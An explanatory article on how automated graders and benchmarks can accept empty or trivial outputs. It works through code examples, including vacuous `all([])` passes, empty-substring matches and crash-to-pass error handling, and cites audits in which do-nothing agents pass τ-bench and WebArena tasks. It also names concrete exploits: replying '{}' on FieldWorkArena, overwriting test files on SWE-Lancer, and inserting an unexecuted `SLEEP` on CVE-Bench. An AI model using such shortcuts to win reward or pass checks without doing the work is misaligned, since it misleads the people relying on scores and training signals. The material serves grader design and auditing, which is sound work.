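# Testing automated graders against null and trivial outputs

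## What are automated graders and trivial outputs?

An automated grader is a program or model that decides whether an output is acceptable. The output might be an answer to a maths question, a change to some software, or the state of a database after an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) has worked on it. Researchers also call graders verifiers, checkers or evaluators. Language models now write more than people can read, so much of the judging is automated.

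A trivial output is one produced without attempting the task. The simplest kind is empty, such as a blank answer or an agent run with no actions. A sound grader rejects such outputs on almost every task. Some graders accept them, so their approval of other outputs is weak evidence that the task was done. Whatever a grader examines, trivial or not, is called the candidate.

### Kinds of grader

The oldest kind of automated grader is the unit test, which runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), uses unit tests. According to Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent receives a bug report from a popular Python project and changes the code, and the grader then runs the project's tests. The change passes only if the tests that failed before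 now succeed and the others still do. Benchmarks vary a lot in how thoroughly they test code. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has three tests per task, while its extended version MBPP+ has roughly a hundred, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026).

Answer matching compares the text of an output with the text of a reference answer. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that the company is retiring, lists the basic operations. One returns 1 if the output equals the reference and 0 otherwise, and another returns 1 if the output contains the reference anywhere. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", the first operation rejects "It is Paris". The second accepts it, but also accepts "It is not Paris". In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025)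 tell benchmark designers to check for negation, among other things.

For agents that act on an environment, a grader can check the environment's final state instead of what the agent wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

Some qualities, such as the clarity of an explanation, can't be checked against a reference string or database row, so designers use an LLM judge. This is a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, often with a rubric, a list of criteria. Anthropic's sample rubric for an agent handling a refund includes showing empathy for the customer's frustration and explaining the resolution clearly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate a score. Each criterion has a weight, the judge returns 1 if the response meets the criterion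 and 0 if not, and a formula combines the verdicts into one score. Criteria for behaviour the designer wants to discourage can have negative weights.

Real benchmarks mix these. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses exact matching, substring matching, state comparison and an LLM judge for different tasks.

### Uses of a verdict

The most visible use of automated graders is computing benchmark scores, which are usually the share of tasks on which the grader accepted the model's work. Another use is choosing among samples, where a model produces several candidates for one task and a program keeps one that the grader accepts.

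Developers also use graders' verdicts to train models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers the same prompt several times and the grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A common training algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm has no other information about quality, so it reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including answers accepted by mistake.

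Finally, a grader's verdict can determine whether an agent's work is finished. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a guide for developers who use coding agents, recommends connecting the agent to the test suite so that a task counts as complete only when the tests run without errors. One way to do this is with a stop hook, a script that runs the tests when the agent tries to end its work. If nobody reads the code afterwards, only the grader has checked it.

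A wrong verdict in a benchmark distorts the reported score. In the other three uses, it changes which outputs people receive or what the next model learns to produce.

### The two errors

A grader can accept a candidate that does not do the task (a false acceptance) or reject one that does (a false rejection). Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a 2026 set of 82 difficult agent tasks, reports counts of both errors and of correct acceptances and rejections. It compares the original verdicts on 1,414 agent runs with the conclusions of a judging model that re-examined each run with access to the task's files and the agent's full record.

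| | Candidate does the task | Candidate does not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | Correct acceptance (134) | False acceptance (9) |
| Grader rejects | False rejection (39) | Correct rejection (1,232) |

About 97% of the verdicts held up. The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad candidates that the graders passed, here 9 of 1,241, or 0.7%. The false-rejection rate is the share of good candidates that they failed, here 39 of 173, or about 23%, although some of those 39 cases came from broken infrastructure rather than the graders. Most candidates were bad, so the overall figure mainly reflects how well the graders handled bad ones. The 0.7% rate should not be taken as typical, because the makers had already spent several rounds repairing or dropping tasks whose graders an agent could satisfy without doing the work, and because the judging model can err too.

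False rejections often result from differences in format. A string comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Anthropic found a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. A subtler cause, described in a programming assignment at Brown University, is that a problem may allow several right answers while the test accepts only one of them.

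Harbor-Index describes a false acceptance in a task from CRUST-Bench, a coding benchmark. An agent could pass the task by hardcoding a particular flag value, because the grader never checked whether the computation that should set the flag had run.

Graders differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies reports that, on a set of 500 maths problems, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same set accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Test suites also err more often by accepting wrong answers. *Veritas* (2026), an audit that ran deliberately bad candidates through the official graders of six benchmarks, found both overly strict and overly lenient grading, and leniency was more common. Testing with trivial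 outputs can find only false acceptances.

### Trivial candidates

Trivial candidates differ in how much effort, or knowledge of the task, they take to make. Roughly from least to most:

- the empty string, a reply of no characters
- an empty data structure, such as a list with no items or a table with no rows
- unchanged code, meaning the program exactly as the agent received it, bug included
- a do-nothing agent, which ends the task at once without acting or replying
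- placeholder text, such as "TODO" or "answer goes here"
- one constant answer, say "B" for every multiple-choice question
- a copy of the prompt, which can satisfy a grader that searches for words the question already contains
- a list of every possible answer, which can satisfy a grader that only looks for the right one somewhere in the text

The first four are null candidates, which add no content of their own. A constant answer requires knowing what form answers take, and the full list requires knowing the possible answers. None of these outputs requires knowing which answer is right.

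The full list is the least obvious trivial output, but it matters enough that Zhu and colleagues give it a separate item in their checklist. *Veritas* describes a grader for a genetics task that computes precision over the true genes only, so a candidate could name every gene in the data and lose no marks for the wrong ones.

A null candidate can be correct. An empty list is the right answer to a request for all the spelling mistakes in a document that has none. In some airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the customer requests a change that the rules forbid, such as altering a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. A grader that compares only databases gives the same result to an agent that understood the rule and one that did nothing.

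### A grader for a sorting program

Suppose a grader tests whether a program sorts lists of numbers into ascending order. It gives the program a list and checks that each item in the output y₁, …, yₙ is no larger than the next, that is, yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

The programming tutorial *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, from F# for Fun and Profit, tries out this check in code. The testing tool FsCheck generates 100 random lists, runs the program on each, and applies the check to the result. A correct sorting program passes all 100, but so does a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list.

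The check fails only when it finds two neighbouring items in the wrong order. An output of three items has two neighbouring pairs, but an output of one item or none has no pairs, so it passes. *Week 9*, a course text on formal specifications, also counts the empty list as sorted "vacuously". A pass where the check had nothing to examine is a vacuous pass. An automatic program-repair tool once arrived at much the same "solution" to a real sorting bug.

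The tutorial's first repair is to require that the output be as long as the input. That eliminates the empty list. It does not eliminate a program that takes the first item and repeats it until the length is right, because equal neighbours are in order too. The second repair is to require the same items as the input, each occurring the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 2], the three checks give these results:

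| Output | In order? | Same length? | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] (correct) | pass | pass | pass |
| [ ] | pass | fail | fail |
| [3, 3, 3] | pass | pass | fail |
| [3, 1, 2] (input unchanged) | fail | pass | pass |

The order check is necessary because a program that returns its input unchanged always has the right items, as the last row shows. Only the correct output passes both the order check and the same-items check, so the length check is redundant.

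The tutorial checks that the output contains the same items as the input by crossing them off. For each item of the input, it removes one matching item from the output, and the check fails if there is no match or if anything is left over at the end. Sorting both lists and comparing them would be easier, but that relies on a working sorting program, which is what is being tested. Listing every rearrangement of the input and looking for the output among them is impractical, since ten distinct items already have 3,628,800 arrangements.

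The repaired grader now checks that the output is a permutation of the input and is in increasing order. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a work of formal verification, defines a sorting algorithm by the same two conditions, which must hold for every input list. The grader tries only 100 lists, so it cannot show that a program sorts every list, but a program can no longer pass by returning nothing.

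### The basic test

A simple experiment exposed the first version of the grader as faulty. It gave the grader an output that should fail and checked whether the grader rejected it. The output must actually be wrong for the input being tested. For the input [ ], the empty list is the correct sorted output, so accepting it there is correct. When FsCheck ran the always-empty program against the repaired grader, it reported the one-item list [0] as its counterexample, which is about the smallest input for which an empty output is wrong.

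The same experiment catches cruder faults, such as an unfinished grader. The skeleton grader in OpenAI's documentation is a Python function that returns 1.0, or full marks, for any output, with a comment marking where the developer should put the real logic. If a developer forgot to add that logic, a single empty answer would get full marks and reveal the mistake.

A grader that rejects everything would pass a test that uses only null and trivial outputs, so the test also needs a reference solution, which is a candidate known to be correct. Anthropic recommends making one for each task to show that the task is solvable and to confirm that the graders are set up properly.

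*Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, reports a test of two graders, a set of task verifiers and a judging model, on 549 cases that included successful runs, empty runs and near misses. Both graders rejected every empty run. The verifiers accepted all the successful runs, and the judging model accepted 97.8% of them. Each grader also accepted 6 of the 182 near misses, a weakness that testing with empty runs alone would not have revealed.

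## How can a grader accept an output that contains nothing?

The sorting grader accepted the empty list because the list had no neighbouring pairs to compare. Programmed graders can pass an empty output in several other ways, most of which take only one careless line of code that is easy to overlook because it usually works on ordinary outputs.

### Statements about every member of an empty set

Python's built-in function `all` takes a list of true-or-false values and returns `True` if none of them is false. An empty list contains no false values, so `all([])` returns `True`. Logicians likewise take "every x in S has property P" to mean that no x in S lacks P, which is true when S is empty.

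The convention ensures that checking a list in two parts gives the same result as checking it whole, so `all(A + B)` equals `all(A) and all(B)`. If B is empty, A + B is just A, and the two sides are equal for every A only if `all([])` is true.

The trouble starts when the candidate supplies the list. Suppose a grader checks a research summary for invented references:

```python
def grade(summary):
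    citations = extract_citations(summary)
    return all(exists(c) for c in citations)
```

A grader that rejects any output with an invented citation will fail a summary with nine real citations and one invented one, but it will pass a blank page, which has no citations to reject. Code that checks each citation inside a loop has the same gap, because the loop runs zero times when the output is empty.

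The empty list can also be hard to see in the code. Here a grader compares an output with the expected values item by item:

```python
expected = [4, 8, 15]
output = []
all(a == b for a, b in zip(output, expected))   # True
```

`zip` pairs up the items of two lists and stops at the end of the shorter one. With an empty output it produces no pairs, so `all` returns `True`. The output `[4]` would pass as well. Since Python 3.10, developers can write `zip(output, expected, strict=True)`, which raises an error if the lengths differ. For two plain lists, `output == expected` is simpler and also compares their lengths.

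Adding the condition `len(citations) > 0` to the citation grader would reject the blank page, but a summary with a single real citation would still pass. A stronger fix is to loop over a list from the task instead of the candidate's citations. If the task's author lists the works that any good summary must cite, the grader can run `all(work in citations for work in required)`, which a blank page fails. The grader should stop with an error if `required` is empty, for instance because a file failed to load.

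### The empty string inside every string

In Python, `"Paris" in "It is Paris"` is true, and so is `"" in "Paris"`. A string s contains a string t if s can be split into u, t and v, where u and v may be empty. If t is the empty string, this split always exists, because u can be empty and v can be all of s.

Whether this matters depends on which string the grader looks for in which:

| Check | If the answer is empty | If the reference is empty |
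|---|---|---|
| `reference in answer` | fails, unless the reference is empty too | accepts every answer |
| `answer in reference` | passes | accepts only an empty answer |

Developers have a reason to look for the answer inside the reference, as the check in the second row does. If the reference is "Paris, France", the answer "Paris" should count, and this check accepts it. Some graders accept a match in either direction, so an empty answer passes every question.

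Rejecting empty answers first only partly fixes the problem, because a substring check would still accept the single letter "r", which appears in "Paris, France". The checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) advises benchmark designers to avoid substring matching on short strings and to use exact or nearly exact matching for short answers. Here, the designer could list "Paris" and "Paris, France" as acceptable answers and require the output to equal one of them.

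The empty set is a subset of every set, just as the empty string is a substring of every string. If a grader checks that a summary is faithful to its source by testing whether every word of the summary occurs in the source, an empty summary will always pass.

### Two empties that match

Even a strict equality check accepts an empty output if the thing on the other side is empty too. Consider a benchmark in which a model writes database queries. The grader runs the model's query and a reference query on a test database and compares the rows that come back. One question asks which customers have cancelled more than five orders, and in the small test database nobody has. The reference query returns no rows, and so does this one:

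```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE 1 = 0
```

The condition is never true, so the query returns nothing on any database, yet the grader accepts it. The grader would also accept a query with a real mistake, such as one that looks for fifty cancelled orders instead of five. To fix this, the test database needs some customers with six or more cancelled orders, so that the correct result has rows, and some with exactly five, so that a query with "five or more" gives a different result.

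Designers sometimes want to keep a case where the correct result is empty. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built on images and videos from factories, warehouses and shops. In some of its tasks, an agent has to look for a particular safety violation and file a report for each one it finds. If a video shows no violations, the correct number of reports is zero, which is also what an agent produces if it never opens the video. τ-bench has the same problem in customer-service tasks where the database should stay unchanged.

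When a video shows no violations, the grader can require the agent to state that it found none. An empty output then fails, but an agent that always writes "no violations" would still pass. The designer therefore also needs similar videos that do show violations, and should look at the results on both kinds together.

Text can also become empty inside the grader. Before comparing short answers, many graders normalise them, meaning that they remove differences that shouldn't matter. A common recipe converts the text to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles:

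```python
def normalise(text):
    text = text.lower()
    text = re.sub(r"[^\w\s]", "", text)
    text = re.sub(r"\b(a|an|the)\b", "", text)
    return text.strip()

normalise("A") == normalise("")   # True
```

If the question is which musical note orchestras tune to, the reference is "A". The normalisation function deletes it as an article, so a blank answer matches. It also deletes a reference that is only a symbol, such as "+", with the same result. Normalisers that keep only unaccented Latin letters and digits erase more answers. They reduce both "東京" (Tokyo) and "北京" (Beijing) to empty strings, so each city matches the other.

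Designers can find these cases by normalising every reference when the benchmark loads and listing those that come out empty. For these, the grader can compare the original text instead. Wang and colleagues' checklist also includes testing normalisation functions on pairs of inputs that should not match.

### Errors that turn into passes

A grader can crash while checking an output, and its author has to decide what happens then. Empty or malformed outputs are more likely than ordinary ones to cause a crash, so the decision matters most for outputs that should fail.

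MLE-bench tests agents on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent submits a file of predictions, a metric gives the file a score, and a good enough score earns a medal. According to Wang and colleagues, one wrapper around all the competitions' metrics catches any exception (Python's name for an error that interrupts a program) and returns `None` in place of a score. Later code does not treat the missing score as a failure. In simplified form, the fault looks like this:

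```python
def score(submission, answers):
    try:
        return metric(submission, answers)
    except Exception:
        return None

result = score(submission, answers)
failed = result is not None and result < cutoff
```

If the metric crashes, `result` is `None` and `failed` is false. Wang and colleagues say a submission can cause this if its format passes an earlier check but the metric can't handle its values. They claim only that the run isn't logged as a failure, not that it wins a medal. But anyone who counted every run without a logged failure as a success would count this one too.

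The repair is to make failure the default and require evidence for a pass:

```python
passed = result is not None and result >= cutoff
```

A missing score can also be `nan` ("not a number"), which the numerical library NumPy returns, with a warning, as the average of an empty list. Any `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` comparison with `nan` is false. A grader that rejects when `score < 0.5` therefore accepts an output scored `nan`, while one that accepts when `score >= 0.5` rejects it.

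Error handling can also turn a malformed output into an empty one. Reward code that PyTorch publishes for a set of school maths problems replaces any answer whose tags it cannot parse with an empty string, then sends that string to the scoring function. This is safe if the scoring function rejects empty strings, but one of the lenient substring checks would accept the malformed answer.

A grader can also miss an error when one program passes its output to another. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero conventionally means success. Many graders run a test suite and check only this number. But the command `pytest | tee log.txt`, which runs the tests and saves a copy of their output, normally returns the exit code of `tee`, the program that saves the copy. If `tee` succeeds, the grader receives zero no matter how many tests failed. In Bash, the `pipefail` setting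 corrects this.

A test run can also succeed because it contained no tests. Suppose the task is to write tests for existing code, and the grader runs `python -m unittest` and accepts an exit code of zero. A do-nothing agent writes no tests. Before Python 3.12, `unittest` reported 0 tests run, printed "OK" and returned zero. Since 3.12 it returns 5 when it finds no tests, as pytest already did. The same grader can therefore accept a null candidate on one machine and reject it on another with a newer version of Python.

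Pytest still returns zero, not the new exit code, if it finds tests but skips all of them. For a task that comes with its own tests, the grader should keep a list of their names and require a reported pass for each one. When the agent writes the tests, no such list exists in advance, but the grader can run them on a deliberately broken copy of the code and require at least one to fail.

### Reference answers that cannot be parsed

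The reference can also cause the error. Maths graders usually parse the reference and the answer into mathematical expressions so that "1/2" and "0.5" can match. Sometimes the reference does not parse, and the grader has nothing to compare the answer to.

Hugging Face had this problem in open-r1, its public project to reproduce the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A March 2025 bug report, *Fail to parse gold solution* (Lynnzake, 2025), quotes the code. If the reference answer could not be parsed, the function gave the model's answer a reward of 1, with the comment "we reward 1 to skip this example", so even a blank answer got full marks.

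The comment makes some sense for training, where only differences between rewards for the same prompt matter. If every answer gets 1, the accuracy reward doesn't push the model toward any of them. Any other constant would have the same effect.

The constant does affect the average reward, which developers use to track the model's performance. If 20% of the references do not parse and the model answers 30% of the remaining questions correctly, the reported accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. A model that returned only blanks would score 0.2.

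References failed to parse for ordinary reasons. The old code looked only for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, so it could not reliably read a plain "6". In the discussion under Lynnzake's report, another user posted a log in which the reference solution field held only empty strings, although the correct answer, 10 − 2√5, was in a different field. A third user blamed a default setting that removes dataset columns the training program treats as unused.

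Developers disagreed about how to fix this. In *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…*, an earlier proposal for open-r1, agulati18 suggested a "neutral" reward of 0.5. A second developer doubted that 0.5 was neutral and preferred to skip the examples. agulati18 replied that skipping them would raise the reported accuracy if the unparseable questions tend to be the hard ones, and that scores would not be comparable between models with different numbers of skipped questions.

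The point about hard questions is good, but the one about comparability is weaker, because whether a reference parses depends on the dataset and the parser, not the model. Two models tested on the same questions with the same parser lose the same questions. A score of 0.5 also only reduces the original fault, since a blank answer still earns half marks.

*Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025), which Hugging Face adopted on 1 April 2025, skips examples whose reference answer cannot be parsed. It replaced their reward of 1 with `None`, which excludes them from training. lewtun's stated reason was that accuracy had looked high at the start of training simply because references could not be parsed. The change also enabled the parser to read plain numbers and added a test with a wrong answer to a question whose reference is not in LaTeX. The old code failed that test because it gave the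 wrong answer a reward of 1.

TRL, Hugging Face's general library for training language models, adopted the same rule later. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the documentation for version 0.25.0, describes an accuracy reward that compares normalised text when parsing fails. With that fallback, an empty answer would match an empty reference. In version 1.3.0, the function returns `None` if the reference does not parse, according to the later edition of *Reward Functions*.

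Wang and colleagues' checklist tells designers not to silently exclude failed or crashed tasks from the total. A grader can still skip a question without breaking this rule if it records whether the answer or the reference caused the error. An answer that can't be parsed is a failure and should score zero. If the reference can't be parsed, the error doesn't show whether the answer is right, so leaving the question out is reasonable, provided the developer reports how many questions were left out. Finding these references before training starts is better still, and one reviewer of lewtun's change asked whether the project should filter its datasets for this reason.

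### Checks of presence or format

Some graders never look at the content. A grader for a task that asks for a report in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, might do only this:

```python
def grade(reply):
    data = json.loads(reply)
    return isinstance(data, dict)
```

The first line of the function raises an error if the reply is not valid JSON, and the second checks that the reply is an object, meaning a set of named fields. The reply `{}` passes because it is a valid object with no fields. In a comparison of grading methods, Scale AI describes programmatic checks as "blind to anything they were not written to check".

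Developers often deliberately write checks that test only the format. TRL has a reward function that returns 1 if the model puts its reasoning between a pair of tags and 0 otherwise. In Hugging Face's example, a response with "This is my reasoning" between the tags, followed by "This is my answer", earns the full reward. This does no harm if a second reward checks the answer, but the function used alone would give full marks to placeholder text.

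In April 2026 Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, published a post titled *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*. It reportedly described an agent that replied `{}` to all 890 tasks in the FieldWorkArena benchmark and passed every one, because the grader checked that a reply existed but not what it contained.

This is hard to reconcile with the grader that Takahashi and colleagues describe, in which a separate program compares the log of the agent's run with the correct answer and a language model judges whether the reply contains the required information. An empty object contains none, so that program should reject it on nearly every task. The benchmark may have had two ways of reaching a verdict, only one of which checked the reply. Designers can have a sound comparison function and forget to use it, and Wang and colleagues' checklist includes verifying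 that the validation functions a grader imports are called.

It isn't clear whether Fujitsu has repaired the flaw in *FieldWorkArena*. The instructions in the benchmark's code repository include a scoring script that takes the correct answers as an input, and the update log lists a new evaluation script on 22 April 2026. Neither mentions a change to the check that accepted the empty object, so users should score their runs with the separate scoring program.

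Takahashi and colleagues report that that program seldom rejects correct answers but often accepts incorrect ones. For tasks whose answer is a list, they suggest having it grade each item separately.

A format check can accept an output with no real content, even after it has been tightened. In JSON Schema, a language for describing the structure of JSON documents, every field is optional unless the schema marks it as required, so a schema that describes ten fields can still accept `{}`. Requiring the fields rules out the empty object but still allows ten empty strings. Setting a minimum length rules those out but can still allow "TODO". To check whether the agent did the task, the grader has to compare the output with correct values or with facts about the input.

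### Scores that count only faults

A grader that starts at full marks and subtracts for each mistake gives an empty output full marks, because an empty output contains no mistakes. In Python, `not any(is_false(c) for c in claims)` is true when `claims` is empty, for the same reason that `all([])` is true.

The best-known example is TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, and it counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim. "I have no comment" makes no claim, so a model that gives this answer to every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness. TruthfulQA therefore has a second score for whether an answer is informative, on which "I have no comment" scores zero. Its main combined figure was the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The best model of the time, a version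 of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

Measures of factual precision have the same weakness. Precision is the share of an output's claims that are right:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), where TP (true positives) is the number of correct claims and FP (false positives) is the number of incorrect ones. For an empty output this is 0/0, which is undefined, so the programmer has to choose a value. Choosing 1 because the output contains no errors gives the empty output a perfect score. Choosing 0 fixes that case, but an output with a single safe claim, such as "Marie Curie was a person", still has a precision of 1.

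Designers usually repair this by also measuring recall, the share of the expected claims that the output contains. A common way of combining the two is the F₁ score:

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

FN (false negatives) is the number of expected claims missing from the output. For an empty output, TP and FP are both 0. If the reference has at least one claim, FN is above 0, so F₁ is 0 without a special rule. If the reference has no claims either, the two match, but the formula is again 0/0.

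Measuring recall requires a list of expected claims, which doesn't exist for open-ended writing. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a generated biography into single facts and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. It leaves out prompts that a model declined to answer, so a model could raise its score by answering only about very famous people. Min and colleagues therefore also report the share of prompts that each model answered.

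Penalties used in training are the simplest scores of this type. TRL has one for answers that are too long. In Hugging Face's example, the maximum length is 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the penalty starts after 80. An answer of 90 tokens gets −0.5, and one of more than 100 gets −1. Any answer of up to 80 tokens, including an empty one, gets 0, the best possible score. The penalty is meant to be used with other rewards, and training discourages empty answers only if one of those rewards is large enough and goes only to correct answers.

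### Test inputs that cannot separate right from wrong

A grader can compare every output with the correct value, handle every error properly and still pass a trivial program, if the inputs are badly chosen. The function relu, common in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues point out that random negative numbers reveal nothing about it:

```python
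def relu(x):
    return max(0, x)

def candidate(x):
    return 0

inputs = [-3, -1.5, -0.2]
all(candidate(x) == relu(x) for x in inputs)   # True
```

The correct output for each of these inputs is 0, so a program that always returns 0 gives three correct answers. The grader made three real comparisons, so this is not a vacuous pass, but those comparisons could not distinguish the two programs.

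A set of test inputs can reject a wrong program only if the program's output differs from the correct one on at least one of them. If each random input has probability p of revealing a difference, the chance that n independent inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the inputs for relu are equally likely to be positive or negative, p is 1/2, and five inputs fail to catch the constant program about 3% of the time. If the generator produces only negative numbers, p is 0, and adding more inputs doesn't help.

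If every test list were already in order, even the repaired sorting grader would accept a program that returns its input unchanged.

Graders for numerical code usually accept small deviations because computers round decimal numbers, and this allowance can also hide a wrong output. If the allowed deviation is 0.01 and the correct outputs are all around 0.002, a program that always returns 0 will pass. The designer can prevent this by choosing inputs with larger outputs or by measuring the deviation relative to the correct value.

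Zhu and colleagues discuss relu as part of fuzz testing, in which a grader runs the candidate and a correct program on automatically generated inputs and compares the results. They recommend generating inputs that affect the output and varying their data types, value ranges and memory layout. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics processors, relies on fuzz testing. Zhu and colleagues found that gaps in its tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. That figure covers all gaps in the inputs, so it does not measure how many of the programs were as trivial as a constant zero.

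## How well have agents that do nothing scored on published benchmarks?

A do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had scored about 35%. Zhu and colleagues published the comparison in July 2025 in an audit of ten agent benchmarks. They also produced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items for benchmark designers.

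### The audit of ten benchmarks

The auditors began with the benchmarks that eight large AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cited when they released models between January 2024 and March 2025. They added award-winning academic benchmarks, bringing the total to 78. Most of these don't test agents. From a shortlist of 17 that do, the auditors picked ten with public code, covering a range of skills and grading methods. They favoured popular benchmarks, so the results don't show how often benchmarks in general fail.

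For each benchmark, the auditors gave one point for every checklist item it satisfied, then ran experiments to measure the faults they had found. Apart from items on how developers report results, the checklist covers two kinds of validity:

- Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. A shortcut breaks this, and so does a bug that makes the task impossible.
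- Outcome validity means that the grader accepts the result if and only if the agent did the task.

Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, and seven failed on outcome validity. Only Cybench, a set of computer-security tasks, satisfied every item for both.

The audit's failure counts don't show how many benchmarks a do-nothing agent can pass, because a benchmark failed if it missed a single item. MLE-bench, for example, counts as a task-validity failure only because its instructions don't tell agents which versions of the tools they have. The audit describes do-nothing agents passing tasks on two of the ten benchmarks, τ-bench and WebArena. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work, but only by overwriting the test files. On BIRD, where models write database queries, a do-nothing agent scored 0%.

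### τ-bench step by step

In τ-bench, made by the software company Sierra, a language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. The agent also gets a document with the company's rules. *Tau-Bench*, a blog guide to the benchmark, gives the grading formula:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the required information. Each is otherwise 0, and the agent passes only if both are 1.

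In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The grading goes like this:

1. A competent agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses.
2. The expected final database is the same as the initial one, and the agent changed nothing, so r_action is 1.
3. The task lists no required information, so r_output is 1 whatever the agent wrote.

A do-nothing agent skips step 1 and gets the same result. According to Zhu and colleagues, such intentionally unsolvable tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. The airline set has 50 tasks and the retail set has 115, according to the wiki article *τ-bench* on systems-analysis.ru, so the do-nothing agent passes 19 airline tasks and about seven retail ones.

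The do-nothing agent's 38% score is better supported than the claim that it beats GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 35% is lower by only one or two tasks out of 50, and Sierra's *tau-bench* repository lists a GPT-4o agent at 42%.

The do-nothing agent compares better with real agents on τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Real agents are inconsistent, so their scores fall as k rises. On the retail tasks, Sierra's GPT-4o agent dropped from 60% at k = 1 to 38% at k = 4. A do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k because it behaves the same way every time.

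Newer models have also scored below the 38% floor. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton University, 13 of the 26 entries scored below 38% on the 50 airline tasks. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, scored 56% with a scaffold made for τ-bench but 18% with the general-purpose one in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the leaderboard.

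The lowest entry, DeepSeek R1 with the general-purpose scaffold, passed five tasks (10%), so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that it could have passed by doing nothing. Unless those runs broke down for technical reasons, the agent changed records it should have left alone. So on these tasks the grader does catch agents that grant requests they should refuse.

Zhu and colleagues also describe an agent that recites the whole database to the customer. Some tasks require the reply to contain a particular string, which may be as short as "4", and a substring check will find it when the agent recites everything.

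In the audit, reciting the database works on 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. These are gains over doing nothing, whereas the audit's 40% overestimate is the total for airline tasks. An agent that only recites leaves the database unchanged, so it passes the same 38% of airline tasks as the do-nothing agent, plus the 2% that require text. The retail total is 6% + 3.6% = 9.6%. Reciting adds one airline task and about four retail tasks to the do-nothing agent's passes.

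"Overestimate" is accurate for these two agents, which deserve zero. But an agent that looked up all 19 bookings and properly refused has earned those passes, so τ-bench doesn't inflate every agent's score by 38 points.

### WebArena and CVE-Bench

WebArena also contains requests that an agent can't fulfil, with "N/A" as the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the LLM judge grading these requests accepts an empty reply as correct. They report a score of 4.4 for the do-nothing agent, presumably a percentage of all tasks. They estimate that WebArena's grading faults together inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

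This fault is easier to fix than τ-bench's, because WebArena's grader already takes the reply as input, while τ-bench's doesn't use it at all for these tasks. WebArena's grader could reject an empty reply before calling the judge.

The auditors used CVE-Bench, which was not one of the ten, to show how the checklist could improve a benchmark. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. One of its attacks is time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker adds a condition to a database query and makes the database pause if the condition is true. The response time shows whether it is true, so the attacker can extract secret data by testing one condition at a time.

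The grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database's log. But the log records the full text of a query even if the database doesn't run every part of it. For example, `IF(1 = 0, SLEEP(5), 0)` puts `SLEEP` in the log but never runs it, because the condition is always false. Agents could pass by adding `SLEEP` anywhere in a query, and Zhu and colleagues report that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. A do-nothing agent would fail this check because its log would contain no `SLEEP`, so a tester would need a trivial candidate that includes the keyword to find the fault.

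The auditors found another fault in CVE-Bench because agents consistently passed one task in trial runs. The task required agents to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact the server directly, without attacking the application. After the auditors blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%.

### The dispute over impossible tasks

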